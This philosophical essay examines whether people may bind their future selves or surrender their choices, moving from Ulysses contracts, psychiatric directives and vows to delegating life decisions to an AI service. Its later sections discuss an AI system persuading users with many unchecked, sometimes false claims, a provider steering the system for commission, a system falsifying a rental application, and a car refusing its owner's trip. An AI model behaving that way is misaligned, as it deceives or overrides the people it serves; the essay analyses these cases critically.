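Most objections to Ruth's contract concern what happens after she changes her mind. A defender can ask why the Ruth who wants to leave should count for more than the Ruth who signed, since both are deciding about the same life. On one view, Ruth can use her right of self-determination by making a commitment she can't undo, while the opposing view holds that she no longer has that right once she can't act on a change of mind.

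Philosophers usually discuss whether a person may bind their later self using a story from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and survive. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be untied. An agreement in which someone asks others to override her later wishes is called a Ulysses contract. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the earlier Ulysses or the later one.

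### Elster and Schelling on self-command

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster treats self-binding as a sensible response to one's own weakness. As Verbeek explains Elster's view, a person commits herself when she acts now in a way that leaves her fewer options later. Elster doubts that anyone can choose against her own preferences, because he thinks that what a person prefers is what she chooses when she has the choice. On this view, Ulysses needs to be tied to the mast because he will prefer to go to the Sirens once their song begins, and a firm resolution would not stop him.

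The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that "full freedom entails the freedom to bind oneself", since other people will rely on a promise only if they think its maker has to keep it. Under the law, a person can make a binding promise to someone else but not to herself. In Schelling's example, a woman who checks into a "fat farm" to lose weight cannot authorise the managers to keep her there when she asks to leave. She can make their payment conditional on keeping her there, but she can't sue them for letting her go.

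Schelling saw this as a gap in the law and imagined ways to fill it. People might register as customers whom bars may not serve, or let a clinic hold them until they had gone thirty days without smoking. If a patient screamed to get out, an inspector would check whether she only wanted cigarettes.

Schelling was not sure he wanted such laws, however. The wrong self might act first, so that a drinker could bind his sober self to keep alcohol in the house. A man who had sworn never to smoke might learn that he was dying anyway and want a cigarette. Schelling worried most that others would pressure people into these commitments. He asked who could believe that couples acted voluntarily if they could give up divorce for ever when they applied for a marriage licence. He concluded that only experience could show whether a power to make binding vows would do more good than harm.

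The opposing view is that the person asking to leave should decide, if she is of sound mind. It is her life now, and she has the experience of the commitment that Mill thought people lacked when they signed. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, reports that most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from what they promised her. On this view, the managers of the fat farm should let her leave, whatever she told them on the first day.

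### Which self to trust

*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional idea that people make such commitments when calm, to prevent decisions they would otherwise make in the heat of the moment. If that were always so, others should trust the earlier self. But someone can also bind herself in a passion and want her freedom back once she is calm. Ruth might sign her contract in despair after losing a job, and calmly ask to leave it ten years later.

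Schelling mentions another test in a note, this one from Elster. Usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and takes steps to restrain the other, who thinks only about the present. Elster suggested treating the planner as the authentic self. The test works well for Ulysses, since the man straining at the ropes has no plan beyond reaching the Sirens. But it does not help Martin, because the Ruth who wants to leave him may have plans for the next thirty years.

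Schelling came to doubt that one self had to be authentic and the other an impostor. He described a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands that he may die without it, but he still begs them to stop. Later he bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered whether his thanks would show that the sailors had been right. The grateful Ahab is no longer the one in pain, and if you hurt one man to save another, the second man's gratitude doesn't show that you were right to do it.

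This objection seems too sceptical about Ahab, who suffers briefly and then gets his life back, but it is stronger against long commitments. If Ruth spends her forties and fifties regretting her contract and is glad of it at seventy, her gratitude cannot simply cancel twenty years of wanting to leave.

### Parfit's Russian

The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which nothing clouds the later self's judgement, whereas one might say that pain or craving does so in the cases so far. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals,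 she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Parfit thought she might reasonably refuse. On his Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which vary in strength. If the connections between the young socialist and the middle-aged landowner are weak enough, she may regard the landowner as a "later self" and think that she made her promise to somebody else. The landowner then could not release her from it, any more than a stranger could. Parfit used the example again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and "Parfit and the Russians" discusses it as a case in which his account of identity affects what promises require.

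The example explains why the wife might feel bound, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to bind himself. Parfit saw that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but that I can plausibly commit only my present self to do the helping. If the later landowner is a different person, the young man had no more authority over him than parents have over their grown-up son. He even gave away land that his later self would inherit.

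Readers may also sympathise with the young man because they like his cause. Suppose a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give anything to the peasants, then becomes a socialist at fifty and wants to give his land to them. Her loyalty to the man she married would be just as great, but many people would want her to let him do it. If so, their sympathy in Parfit's case comes mostly from concern for the peasants, not from respect for the earlier self's authority.

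A defender of Ruth's lifelong contract therefore faces a dilemma. If Ruth at sixty is the same person as Ruth at forty, then she has changed her mind about her own life, as people of sound mind may usually do. If she is a different person, the younger Ruth had no right to sell her. Parfit's view also implies that the contract should weaken over time, since he thought his view made it more plausible that only short-term promises carry moral weight. This hardly affects a two-year surrender, because few people change that much in two years.

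The defender can still reply that Ruth made her promise to Martin, and that only he can release her. The crew, by contrast, made their promise to Ulysses and for his sake. So Ruth's power to release Martin from holding her to the contract depends partly on whether it serves her purposes or his. If he directs her life for her benefit, he is like the crew. If he does it for his own, she is more like a debtor, and the story of Ulysses doesn't support his claim.

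### Psychiatric self-binding directives

During a manic episode, people with bipolar disorder may act against their deepest values and refuse the treatment they would want if they were well. In a self-binding directive, a patient asks clinicians in advance to treat her in such a crisis even if she objects. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

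The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law provides for these directives. Under an early version of the rules, printed in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2006), a directive lasted a year and the patient could renew it. A new law on compulsory mental health care replaced that system in 2020. The text from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications service, allows anyone aged sixteen or over to make a directive if she can reasonably assess her own interests in the matter. An independent expert has to state whether she can. She and the clinician responsible for her care then write down which circumstances should trigger compulsory care, what it may consist of, how long it may last, when it must stop and how long the directive remains valid.

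The patient may change or withdraw the directive before it expires, but the same formalities apply, including the expert's statement. She can therefore cancel it while she is well, but probably not during the crisis it describes. The directive alone does not allow anyone to treat her by force. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that outside emergencies a judge must authorise compulsory care. The judge has to find that the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate and a last resort.

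Dutch law gives the earlier self less weight when she refuses treatment. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors may treat a patient against her earlier written refusal if she meets the legal criteria for compulsory care. There is some truth in the objection that the law favours whichever self agrees with the psychiatrists, but the criteria require a risk of serious harm, so disagreeing with a doctor is not enough.

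*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. About 5.6 per cent completed it or a parallel version for carers, and the researchers analysed answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77 per cent) thought it was a good idea to respect a care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 120 were undecided and 90 were against.

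The researchers also studied the reasons that 565 respondents wrote down. Of the 463 in favour, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they already gave staff permission to detain them, and that this "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 against, about half had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 40 per cent thought that their decisions could be valid even when they were unwell. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another valued mania as a happy and productive time, and expected psychiatrists to disagree.

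The support is impressive, partly because many respondents knew from experience what they were endorsing. About a third of those who gave reasons had been formally detained at least once, and the share was higher among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent). But the response rate was low, most respondents were white, female and well educated, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. People who answer a long questionnaire about care planning are also probably well at the time, so the survey mostly recorded the views of the self who wants to do the binding, rather than the self who would be bound.

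There is still little evidence on how self-binding directives work in practice. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, report that very few Dutch patients have completed one and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Nauta and Meynen quote their complaint that getting legal authorisation remains complex and slow. The review *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports two meta-analyses in which advance statements reduced involuntary commitments by 23 and 25 per cent. Those figures cover psychiatric directives and crisis plans in general, and a fall in commitments is an odd measure of success for self-binding, since a patient may write a directive because she wants doctors to commit her sooner.

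The same review describes work by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), who compared research with patients, professionals and others in three European countries. Participants worried little or not at all that the patient in crisis might be a different person from the one who signed. Philosophers apparently worry more about Parfit's question than the people who would use these directives do, perhaps because a patient with an episodic illness expects her old self back within weeks or months.

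Directives are harder to defend when the later self can still think clearly. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that advocates have usually wanted to enforce such contracts when the patient is most likely legally competent. Most of the British respondents, by contrast, seemed to assume that doctors would override them only once they could no longer decide for themselves. A directive that applies only then hardly conflicts with the right of self-determination, because the patient could not have exercised that right at the time.

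### Gambling self-exclusion

A clouded mind does not seem to be the only ground for holding someone to an earlier decision, since gambling self-exclusion also binds people who are thinking clearly. In Britain, a person can use a free scheme called GAMSTOP to shut herself out of all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. She cannot cancel before the period ends, and the companies must turn her away even if she is calm and simply wants to bet on the Grand National.

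The scheme resembles Schelling's list of people whom no bar may serve. In Hohfeld's terms, the gambler places a duty on the companies and for a time lacks the power to waive it. But she has not given anyone authority over her. No company may tell her what to do with her evenings or her money, and she was never entitled to make a company take her bets. If she regrets signing up, she loses some entertainment for a few months or years. These limits seem to explain why people accept the scheme even though it takes no account of her state of mind.

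### Enlistment and religious obedience

Soldiers give up much more. A recruit must live where the army sends him, do the work it assigns, and risk his life if ordered to, though he may refuse unlawful orders and keeps some private rights. A first enlistment in the American forces normally carries an eight-year obligation, part of it usually in the reserves. During the Iraq war, the government kept many soldiers past their expected discharge dates. British recruits can leave in the first few months, but after that they generally need the army's permission to leave early.

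A young man may enlist to get away from bad company and learn discipline, and the army then helps him to bind himself. But as Schelling pointed out, the law holds him to his contract because the army has an interest in his service, not to side with his better self against his worse one. He would be just as guilty of desertion if he had enlisted on a whim after seeing a patriotic film. Enlistment thus shows that states will enforce a broad surrender for public purposes such as defence, but it gives no reason to enforce one for Martin's private benefit.

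The vow of obedience in a Catholic religious order comes closer than any other accepted commitment to a lifelong surrender of the right to decide for oneself. A nun who takes perpetual vows promises to obey her superiors for life when they command in accordance with the order's rules. Canon law, the Church's own legal system, first requires her to spend at least a year as a novice and at least three years under temporary vows, and she may leave when those vows expire. To leave after perpetual vows, she needs a dispensation from the Holy See or the local bishop, depending on the order. The Church is supposed to grant it only for very serious reasons.

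Schelling observed that a vow has no standing in law, even if a church supports it. If a nun leaves without a dispensation, she may believe that she is breaking a promise to God, but the police will not bring her back. The vow is therefore permanent in her religion but revocable in law. Her superiors do not own her obedience either, since they are bound by the same rules and an authority outside the convent can release her. Leaving may still be very hard if she has no money, no recent work and no friends outside.

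### Duration, breadth and release

The table sets these commitments beside Ruth's two surrenders to Martin.

| Commitment | Scope | Length | Who can release the person early | Whose purposes it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychiatric directive | Treatment in a crisis she has described | A period stated in it | The patient, while she is well | Mainly the patient's |
| Online gambling self-exclusion in Britain | Licensed gambling websites | Six months, one year or five years | Nobody | The gambler's |
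| Military enlistment | Work, home and much of daily life | Several years | Usually only the armed forces | The state's |
| Perpetual vow of obedience | Whatever the order's rules cover | Life | The Church, though the state lets her leave | The order's religious aims, which she shares when she joins |
| Ruth's fixed-term surrender | Her work | Two years | Martin | Hers or Martin's, depending on the terms |
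| Ruth's lifelong surrender | Everything | Life | Martin | Whatever purposes Martin chooses |

The directive and the gambling ban are narrow, and in both the person decides beforehand what others may do to her. Ulysses likewise told his crew which of his orders to ignore and for how long. In a surrender, Ruth hands over decisions whose content she does not yet know. Martin may choose something that neither the Ruth who signed nor the Ruth who objects would have wanted. So even if self-binding is an exercise of self-determination, accepting a master may not be.

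A binding agreement can also serve someone other than the person who seems to be binding herself. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster says that he changed his mind about constitutions after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people try only to bind others. Elster thought this was too stark but close to the truth, and he noted that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. If Martin drafted Ruth's contract, he may be the one binding her.

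No single feature explains why lifelong surrender is worse than the accepted commitments. Permanence alone doesn't, because a lifelong ban from casinos seems tolerable. Missouri at first offered gamblers only a lifelong ban, though it later let them apply to come off the list after five years. Breadth alone doesn't either, since Ruth could reasonably agree to obey every instruction at a weekend retreat. The lack of early release doesn't explain it either. Nobody can grant early release in the British gambling scheme, and that seems acceptable because so little is at stake.

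The features matter more in combination. A broader commitment does more damage if it was a mistake, and a longer one gives Ruth's values and circumstances more time to change. Both make it more important that someone can release her. Martin is a poor choice because he profits from her staying. Mill proposed an impartial authority for permanent contracts, and the nun can apply to one. If such an authority released Ruth whenever she asked, her lifelong surrender would in effect be a revocable delegation. If it released her only for serious reasons, she would be in the same position as the nun, except that she could not walk out.

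How closely Ruth's fixed-term surrender resembles self-binding depends on its terms. Suppose she knows that she leaves good jobs on impulse, and asks Martin to hold her to her present post for two years unless her health suffers. She has set the aim, the limits and an exception, much as a patient does in a directive. If she instead promises to take whatever job he picks, she is relying on his judgement, and the story of Ulysses no longer supports holding her to her promise. Even in the first case, she will probably be of sound mind when she asks to leave, so there is less reason to override her than to override a patient in a manic episode. Having to pay a modest sum for leaving early might restrain her impulses well enough.

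### What evidence about regret could settle

The case for letting people bind themselves would be stronger if they were nearly always glad of it later. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment was justified. Those patients may not have asked for it in advance, though, and Schelling's doubt about Ahab's thanks also applies to their later approval.

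Better evidence would come from surveying the same people before, during and after the commitment, and comparing them with similar people who could get out. Researchers could offer some gamblers who want a one-year ban the usual binding terms, and others a ban they can cancel with a week's notice. If the gamblers under the binding ban lost less money and were no more likely to regret signing, that would favour binding terms. It would also help to know how many people sign up again when a ban or directive expires because, as Mill's argument about slavery implies, a decision to stay is good evidence only when the person could have left.

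A fixed-term surrender could produce this kind of evidence every two years, unlike a lifelong one. Even good results for most people would not settle what to do about those who regretted the surrender. A court could learn from the results how often it would be forcing someone like Ruth to stay against her will, but it would still have to decide whether her earlier wish gave it the right to do so.

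## Handing life choices to an AI system

Suppose that Ruth, tired of arguing with Martin, signs up for an AI service instead. She gives the company that runs it (the provider) access to her messages, bank account and medical records. The AI chooses her jobs and applies for them, finds her flats, picks the people she dates and sets her weekly spending. It has a better record than Martin and is available at any hour. Ruth tells it that she will do whatever it decides.

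### Who receives what Ruth gives up

Alienation requires a recipient, and Martin could accept Ruth's obedience when she offered it. An AI system generally can't be a recipient in law, because it can't own property, sue, or hold a claim against anybody. The American Law Institute, in its Restatement on agency, denied that a computer program could even be an agent and treated programs as instruments of the people who use them. So if an AI system signs a lease in Ruth's name, she will usually owe the rent as if she had signed it herself, but the system gains no authority over her.

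The provider can be a recipient, because companies hold legal rights. If Ruth's contract obliges her to take whatever job the system picks for the next two years, she owes this to the provider, which gives its instructions through the system. Unlike a brother, a company needn't grow old or die, and its shareholders can sell it, so Ruth could end up owing obedience to people she had never heard of when she signed.

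Suppose instead that she has promised the provider only a monthly fee. She has still waived some of its duties to her, such as the duty not to read her letters, and she has authorised payments from her account. But telling a program that she will obey it gives nobody a claim to her obedience. If the system picks a job for her in Aberdeen and she stays where she is, she wrongs no one. She is only in the habit of complying, as she would be if she always took Martin's advice.

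If a future system had interests of its own and people could wrong it, Ruth might be able to make promises to it. But most objections to accepting a master don't depend on the master being human, so they would apply to such a system much as they apply to Martin.

### The four arrangements with an AI service

The table applies the main views to Ruth's four arrangements. In the two surrenders, she gives the authority to the provider.

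| Arrangement | Every right can be given up | Some interests are too important to give up | Mill | Judgement and responsibility cannot be transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, since she still judges it |
| Revocable delegation | Valid | Valid, and often good for her | Valid, and her staying is evidence that it suits her | Valid, but she remains responsible for what she lets it do |
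| Fixed-term surrender of her work | Binding | Depends on the term and on the cost of leaving | Not void as slavery, but she should probably be free to leave | Does not bind her to do wrong; some would never enforce it |
| Lifelong surrender of everything | Binding if voluntary | Void | Void | Void, unless it leaves her some judgement of her own |

Nobody in this debate objects to advice, even very good advice that Ruth nearly always takes. Hutcheson's point about belief still applies, since her trust should follow the evidence. If a system has found her three good flats, she has some reason to trust its advice about flats, but little reason to trust its advice about whom to marry.

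The views also agree that she may delegate decisions to the system as long as she can take them back, though for different reasons. A libertarian thinks she is using what she owns, while an interest theorist thinks she benefits from the system's judgement and can stop using it if it does badly. Pugh would add that she loses something of value even if the system chooses well, which is a reason to keep some decisions but not a reason to call the delegation invalid.

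Mill would have let Ruth hand her choices to an AI system, though he would have thought less of her for it. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except an ape's ability to imitate. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. But he wanted people to address failings like Ruth's by argument and example, and he would not have used the law to stop her.

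The view about responsibility applies differently to an AI system than to Martin, who shares the blame when he does something wrong on Ruth's behalf. If today's systems are not moral agents, they can't share it. Suppose the system doubles Ruth's salary on a rental application. The landlord can blame Ruth for failing to check the application and the provider for selling a system that falsifies applications, but blaming the system would achieve nothing. Ruth therefore has more reason to supervise the system than she had to supervise Martin, at least when its choices affect others.

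A fixed-term surrender raises a problem that did not arise with Martin. Providers often replace their models, sometimes within months, so the system that directs Ruth's career in the second year may not be the one whose record persuaded her to sign. An interest theorist therefore has more reason to let her leave early. Rothbard and the courts would let her leave in any case, though they differ over how much she might have to pay.

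Block can defend a lifelong surrender only if somebody ends up owning Ruth, so it matters who the recipient is. The provider could own her, and since owners can usually sell what they own, it could then sell her to a competitor. If she tried to make the system itself her master, even Block's contract would fail because there would be no buyer. The other views reject lifelong surrender whoever the recipient is.

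The system's superior judgement does not change this verdict, because Ruth can have the full benefit of it while keeping the power to dismiss the system. If she is afraid of dismissing it on impulse, she could agree to a week's delay before any cancellation takes effect, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up control of her whole life.

### Whether the provider or the system is a master

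A contract that Ruth can cancel may still leave her under somebody's power. Republican political theorists call being subject to another's arbitrary power "domination". Lovett thought slavery was wrong even under a kind master because it involves domination. In a 2021 talk, the political theorist Josiah Ober, drawing on Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, said that servants know a kind master could stop being kind, so they stay wary and restrain themselves in advance.

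The provider comes fairly close to being such a master. Its managers decide what the system aims at, and after years of having it serve Ruth, they may have it favour landlords who pay a commission. If she can't detect the change, object to it or easily go elsewhere, they have power over her even if they never use it. They have much less if she can quickly switch to another service or manage without one. Domination in this sense depends on her alternatives as well as how many decisions she hands over. Someone who lets a service choose everything but can easily leave it may be freer than someone who lets the only employer in town choose her shifts.

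It is harder to say whether the system dominates Ruth. Republicans usually think that domination requires an agent with a will of its own, since bad weather can ruin your plans without dominating you. If the system only carries out the provider's aims, it is part of the provider's power over her, but if it pursued aims nobody had given it, it would come closer to dominating her itself. Even if only moral agents can dominate people, Ruth would still be living under a power she did not control and would have most of the same reasons to object.

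Ober himself casts intelligent machines as the servants. Aristotle thought that slaves would be unnecessary if looms could weave by themselves, and Ober hopes for machines that can do such work under permanent human rule without being harmed by it. He warns that if a machine's intelligence were truly human, forcing it to serve would raise the same moral problem as forcing a person to serve.

Ober also took an objection from Aristotle, who thought that someone who takes orders all her life can become a slave "by practice", because she stops reasoning with others about what is good and gets worse at it. This could happen to Ruth even if she owed obedience to nobody and her provider behaved perfectly. But the objection depends on Aristotle's view that people flourish by using reason and speech to govern themselves together, and someone who would rather garden than take part in governing may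 not accept that view. The objection also doesn't rule out following experts, which Ober thinks democracies must learn to do while keeping the experts accountable.

### "Happy slaves"

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people could lose their autonomy even to a perfectly benevolent system. He assumes that AI will become far more intelligent than people and will act in their best interests. In his scenario, people hand it more decisions as it improves, until those who insist on deciding for themselves can expect worse lives. Banks, employers and other institutions come to prefer the system's decisions and resist human ones. People must then either keep their freedom and do badly, or obey and live comfortably as "happy slaves". Krook thinks they should refuse to obey, because no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy.

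Krook takes the phrase from the history of American slavery, whose defenders claimed that slaves were content. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people who have lost their freedom can't be truly happy.

That conclusion weakens his argument. Douglass was correcting observers who had mistaken misery for joy, and the people he described lived under the threat of the whip. It does not follow that Ruth would be miserable with an AI service. If nobody could be happy without autonomy, a hedonist would have as much reason as Krook to reject the service. To show that autonomy matters apart from happiness, Krook needs an example in which the obedient person really is happy, like Pugh's example of the wise despot.

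The claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy is also too strong. The father in Block's example would give up his freedom to save his child, and he does not seem mistaken about values. Soldiers and nuns give up much of their freedom for causes they believe in. Krook could make the weaker claim that comfort and efficiency are seldom worth the loss of autonomy, which is more plausible and would still count against most of what an AI service offers.

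Krook also compares life under such a system to a conservatorship, in which a judge hands a person's decisions to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule, although she was well enough to tour the world. The case shows how much a person can suffer when someone else runs her life, supposedly for her own good. But a court imposed the arrangement on Spears and she could not end it by asking, whereas Ruth chose her service and can cancel it. The comparison fits the later part of Krook's story better, when a landlord might refuse to consider anyone who had picked a flat without the system's approval.

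Krook considers the reply that people should welcome better decisions. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Against this, he imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the weather is dangerous. But the refusal also protects pedestrians, and Mill would allow society to restrict her driving for their sake. The example concerns self-determination alone only if nobody except the owner is at risk. In that case, the car's accurate assessment of the danger doesn't settle how much risk she should take to see her friend.

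### "Enslaved masters"

The slavery comparison can also treat the AI system as the slave. Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, an essay published by Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, draws on a reading of the German philosopher Hegel. On this reading, a master who has slaves do everything comes to depend on them because he can't achieve anything himself. Green thinks that people who rely on AI for everything will also be "enslaved masters", who choose what they want but can get it only through AI. He adds that recommendations and addictive products will then start to shape what they want.

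Dependence of this kind is not slavery. Ruth depends on surgeons and power station operators, but they have no right to give her orders. Green accepts that people need fire and electricity, but he thinks that depending on another intelligence is "another thing entirely" and compares it to remaining an infant. The comparison fits a person who can no longer form her own plans, but it fits less well when someone decides to live near her sister and has a program search for a flat. Green's worry that people's desires could be shaped is more serious, because a provider that can change what Ruth wants does not need to give her orders.

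Green also denies that people would choose this future voluntarily, because their consent would not be informed. He says that if someone is about to sell herself into slavery, perhaps without realising it, others owe it to her to stop her. Feinberg's soft paternalism would support stopping her long enough to explain what she was doing. If she understood and still wanted the service, Green would need another argument. Stopping her would also go much further than a court refusing to enforce her contract, because it would take away an arrangement she wanted and could still leave.

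The comparison with slavery is helpful in some respects. A person's contentment does not show that an arrangement is acceptable, especially if she can't leave or has forgotten what the alternatives were like. She can also come to depend on somebody else's will without being treated cruelly. But a slaveholder owns the slave's labour, keeps what it earns and uses force against anyone who runs away, whereas Ruth keeps her wages and no one will bring her back if she closes her account. Her arrangement is closer to hiring a very influential adviser, though the comparison becomes more accurate as leaving becomes harder.

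### Delegation in the service of one's own aims

Krook and Green focus mostly on what people lose by delegating. But a service that handles Ruth's energy tariffs gives her more time for her patients and her choir, which she may care about more. In that case, she has used her right of self-determination to decide which decisions deserve her attention. Someone who had to make every choice herself might have much less control over the direction of her life.

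The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes a qualified version of this case. It distinguishes technologies that augment people's abilities, configure their options, simulate their judgement or replace it. An autopilot replaces the pilot's judgement from moment to moment, but pilots still know how to fly, and people still write the rules and review unusual cases. Autonomy therefore shrinks when the machine acts but "reasserts itself in design and oversight".

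Ruth could delegate this way. She might tell the system to keep her rent below a third of her income, never to move her more than an hour from her sister, and to ask before it signs anything. The system would make many choices, but within her own plan. Choosing a partner is harder to delegate this way, because few people could write down beforehand what they want in one. Krook reports that Tinder was testing a feature in which AI makes the selection instead of users swiping through profiles. But someone who meets a man through such a feature still has to decide whether to see him again.

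The Cosmos Institute author doubts that oversight is always enough. People learn to deliberate by making decisions and living with the results, so those who hand their decisions over may still count as autonomous without having the habits of autonomous people. This is a fair worry about someone who delegates everything, but it has less force against someone who delegates the tedious decisions and practises on the important ones. People may disagree about which are which, since some find choosing what to cook a chore and others enjoy it.

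### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each participant considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 15.0 per cent were "the entire amount", 16.0 per cent were "none", and the rest were somewhere in between.

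| Area | Wanted AI to do all of the task | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Participants wanted the AI agent to do more if they trusted it more, and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. On average, participants trusted a human worker, or a human and an AI system working together, more than an AI agent alone.

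Participants who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how it should work. One said that a system arranging appointments should "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues read such answers as a preference for bounded autonomy, in which AI does much of the work and people keep the final say. But only 8.8 per cent of the answers they could classify contained an explicit request for review, approval or some other form of control. Perhaps most participants assumed that they could overrule the system. Or they may not have thought about it, and might accept terms under which they couldn't.

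The survey is better evidence about chores than about Ruth's situation. Respondents said how much of a task they would hand over, and someone could want a system to do all of a task and still want the power to stop it. Everyone in the sample had used AI before and 62 per cent had a positive attitude to it, yet in each area only a minority chose complete automation.

Economists have tried to measure whether people value making decisions apart from the results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants choose between controlling a project and delegating it to another participant. Each stated the minimum effort the other person would have to promise before she would give up control. The researchers then asked how much she valued two plain lotteries, one with the same chances and payoffs as keeping control and the other with those of delegating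 at that minimum effort. If she cared only about the payoffs, she should have valued the two equally. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about a sixth more, so they had demanded extra compensation for giving up control.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found that people kept more decisions for themselves than was best for their earnings. Overconfidence did not explain this, and participants seemed to know they were earning less as a result.

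These experiments support Pugh's claim that people value deciding for its own sake, though they used small sums in artificial settings. They don't support the claim that the right to decide is inalienable, because a participant who asks for a sixth more gives up control when she gets it. The average also doesn't show that some people, like Ruth, might pay to be rid of a decision.

Experts on AI risk treat widespread delegation as a danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers between rounds. One risk was the loss of human agency and autonomy, which included people delegating key decisions to AI and, as a result, feeling disempowered or losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life. 127 of the experts said they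 had expertise in this risk. For each of the 24 risks, including this one, the experts who rated it gave it, on average, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it.

That figure is little help in deciding whether Ruth should use her service. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy. Their scale had no separate category for people who were safe and prosperous but no longer ran their own lives, the case Krook describes. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, who the researchers acknowledge may be more worried than others.

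The experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators were mainly responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks, and that users had moderate responsibility at most. Someone who thinks the right to decide for oneself can be given away entirely might say that Ruth accepted the risks when she signed. Most of these experts would probably reply that the provider still has a duty to build a safe system.

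### Persuasion and consent

Every view that lets Ruth hand over her choices requires her consent to be voluntary. An AI service complicates this because the system that would make her choices can also argue that she should hand them over. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured how persuasive such systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports their four experiments with 6,923 people.

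In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. In a later experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI system increased the average donation per participant by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

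The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to short messages at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

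Hackenburg and colleagues did not study consent to delegate. People may be harder to persuade about their own homes and marriages than about government policy. But they may be easier to persuade if the argument comes from a service they have trusted for years rather than from a stranger, as it did in the experiments.

Being persuaded does not make a choice involuntary. If the system shows Ruth that nurses in Aberdeen earn more and pay less rent, and she moves there, she has decided for good reasons, and it hardly matters how quickly the system produced them. Her consent is more doubtful if some of the reasons are false and she cannot tell. If the system gave her dozens of reasons, she probably has not checked them. Her consent is more doubtful still if the provider chose the arguments and profits from her agreement.

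How much this matters depends on what she signs, because Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when more is at stake. Fifteen minutes with a persuasive system might be enough for a subscription that she can cancel next week, but nowhere near enough for a two-year surrender of her work. For a lifelong surrender, the state would have one more reason to doubt that it could tell genuine consent from the effects of a good sales pitch.

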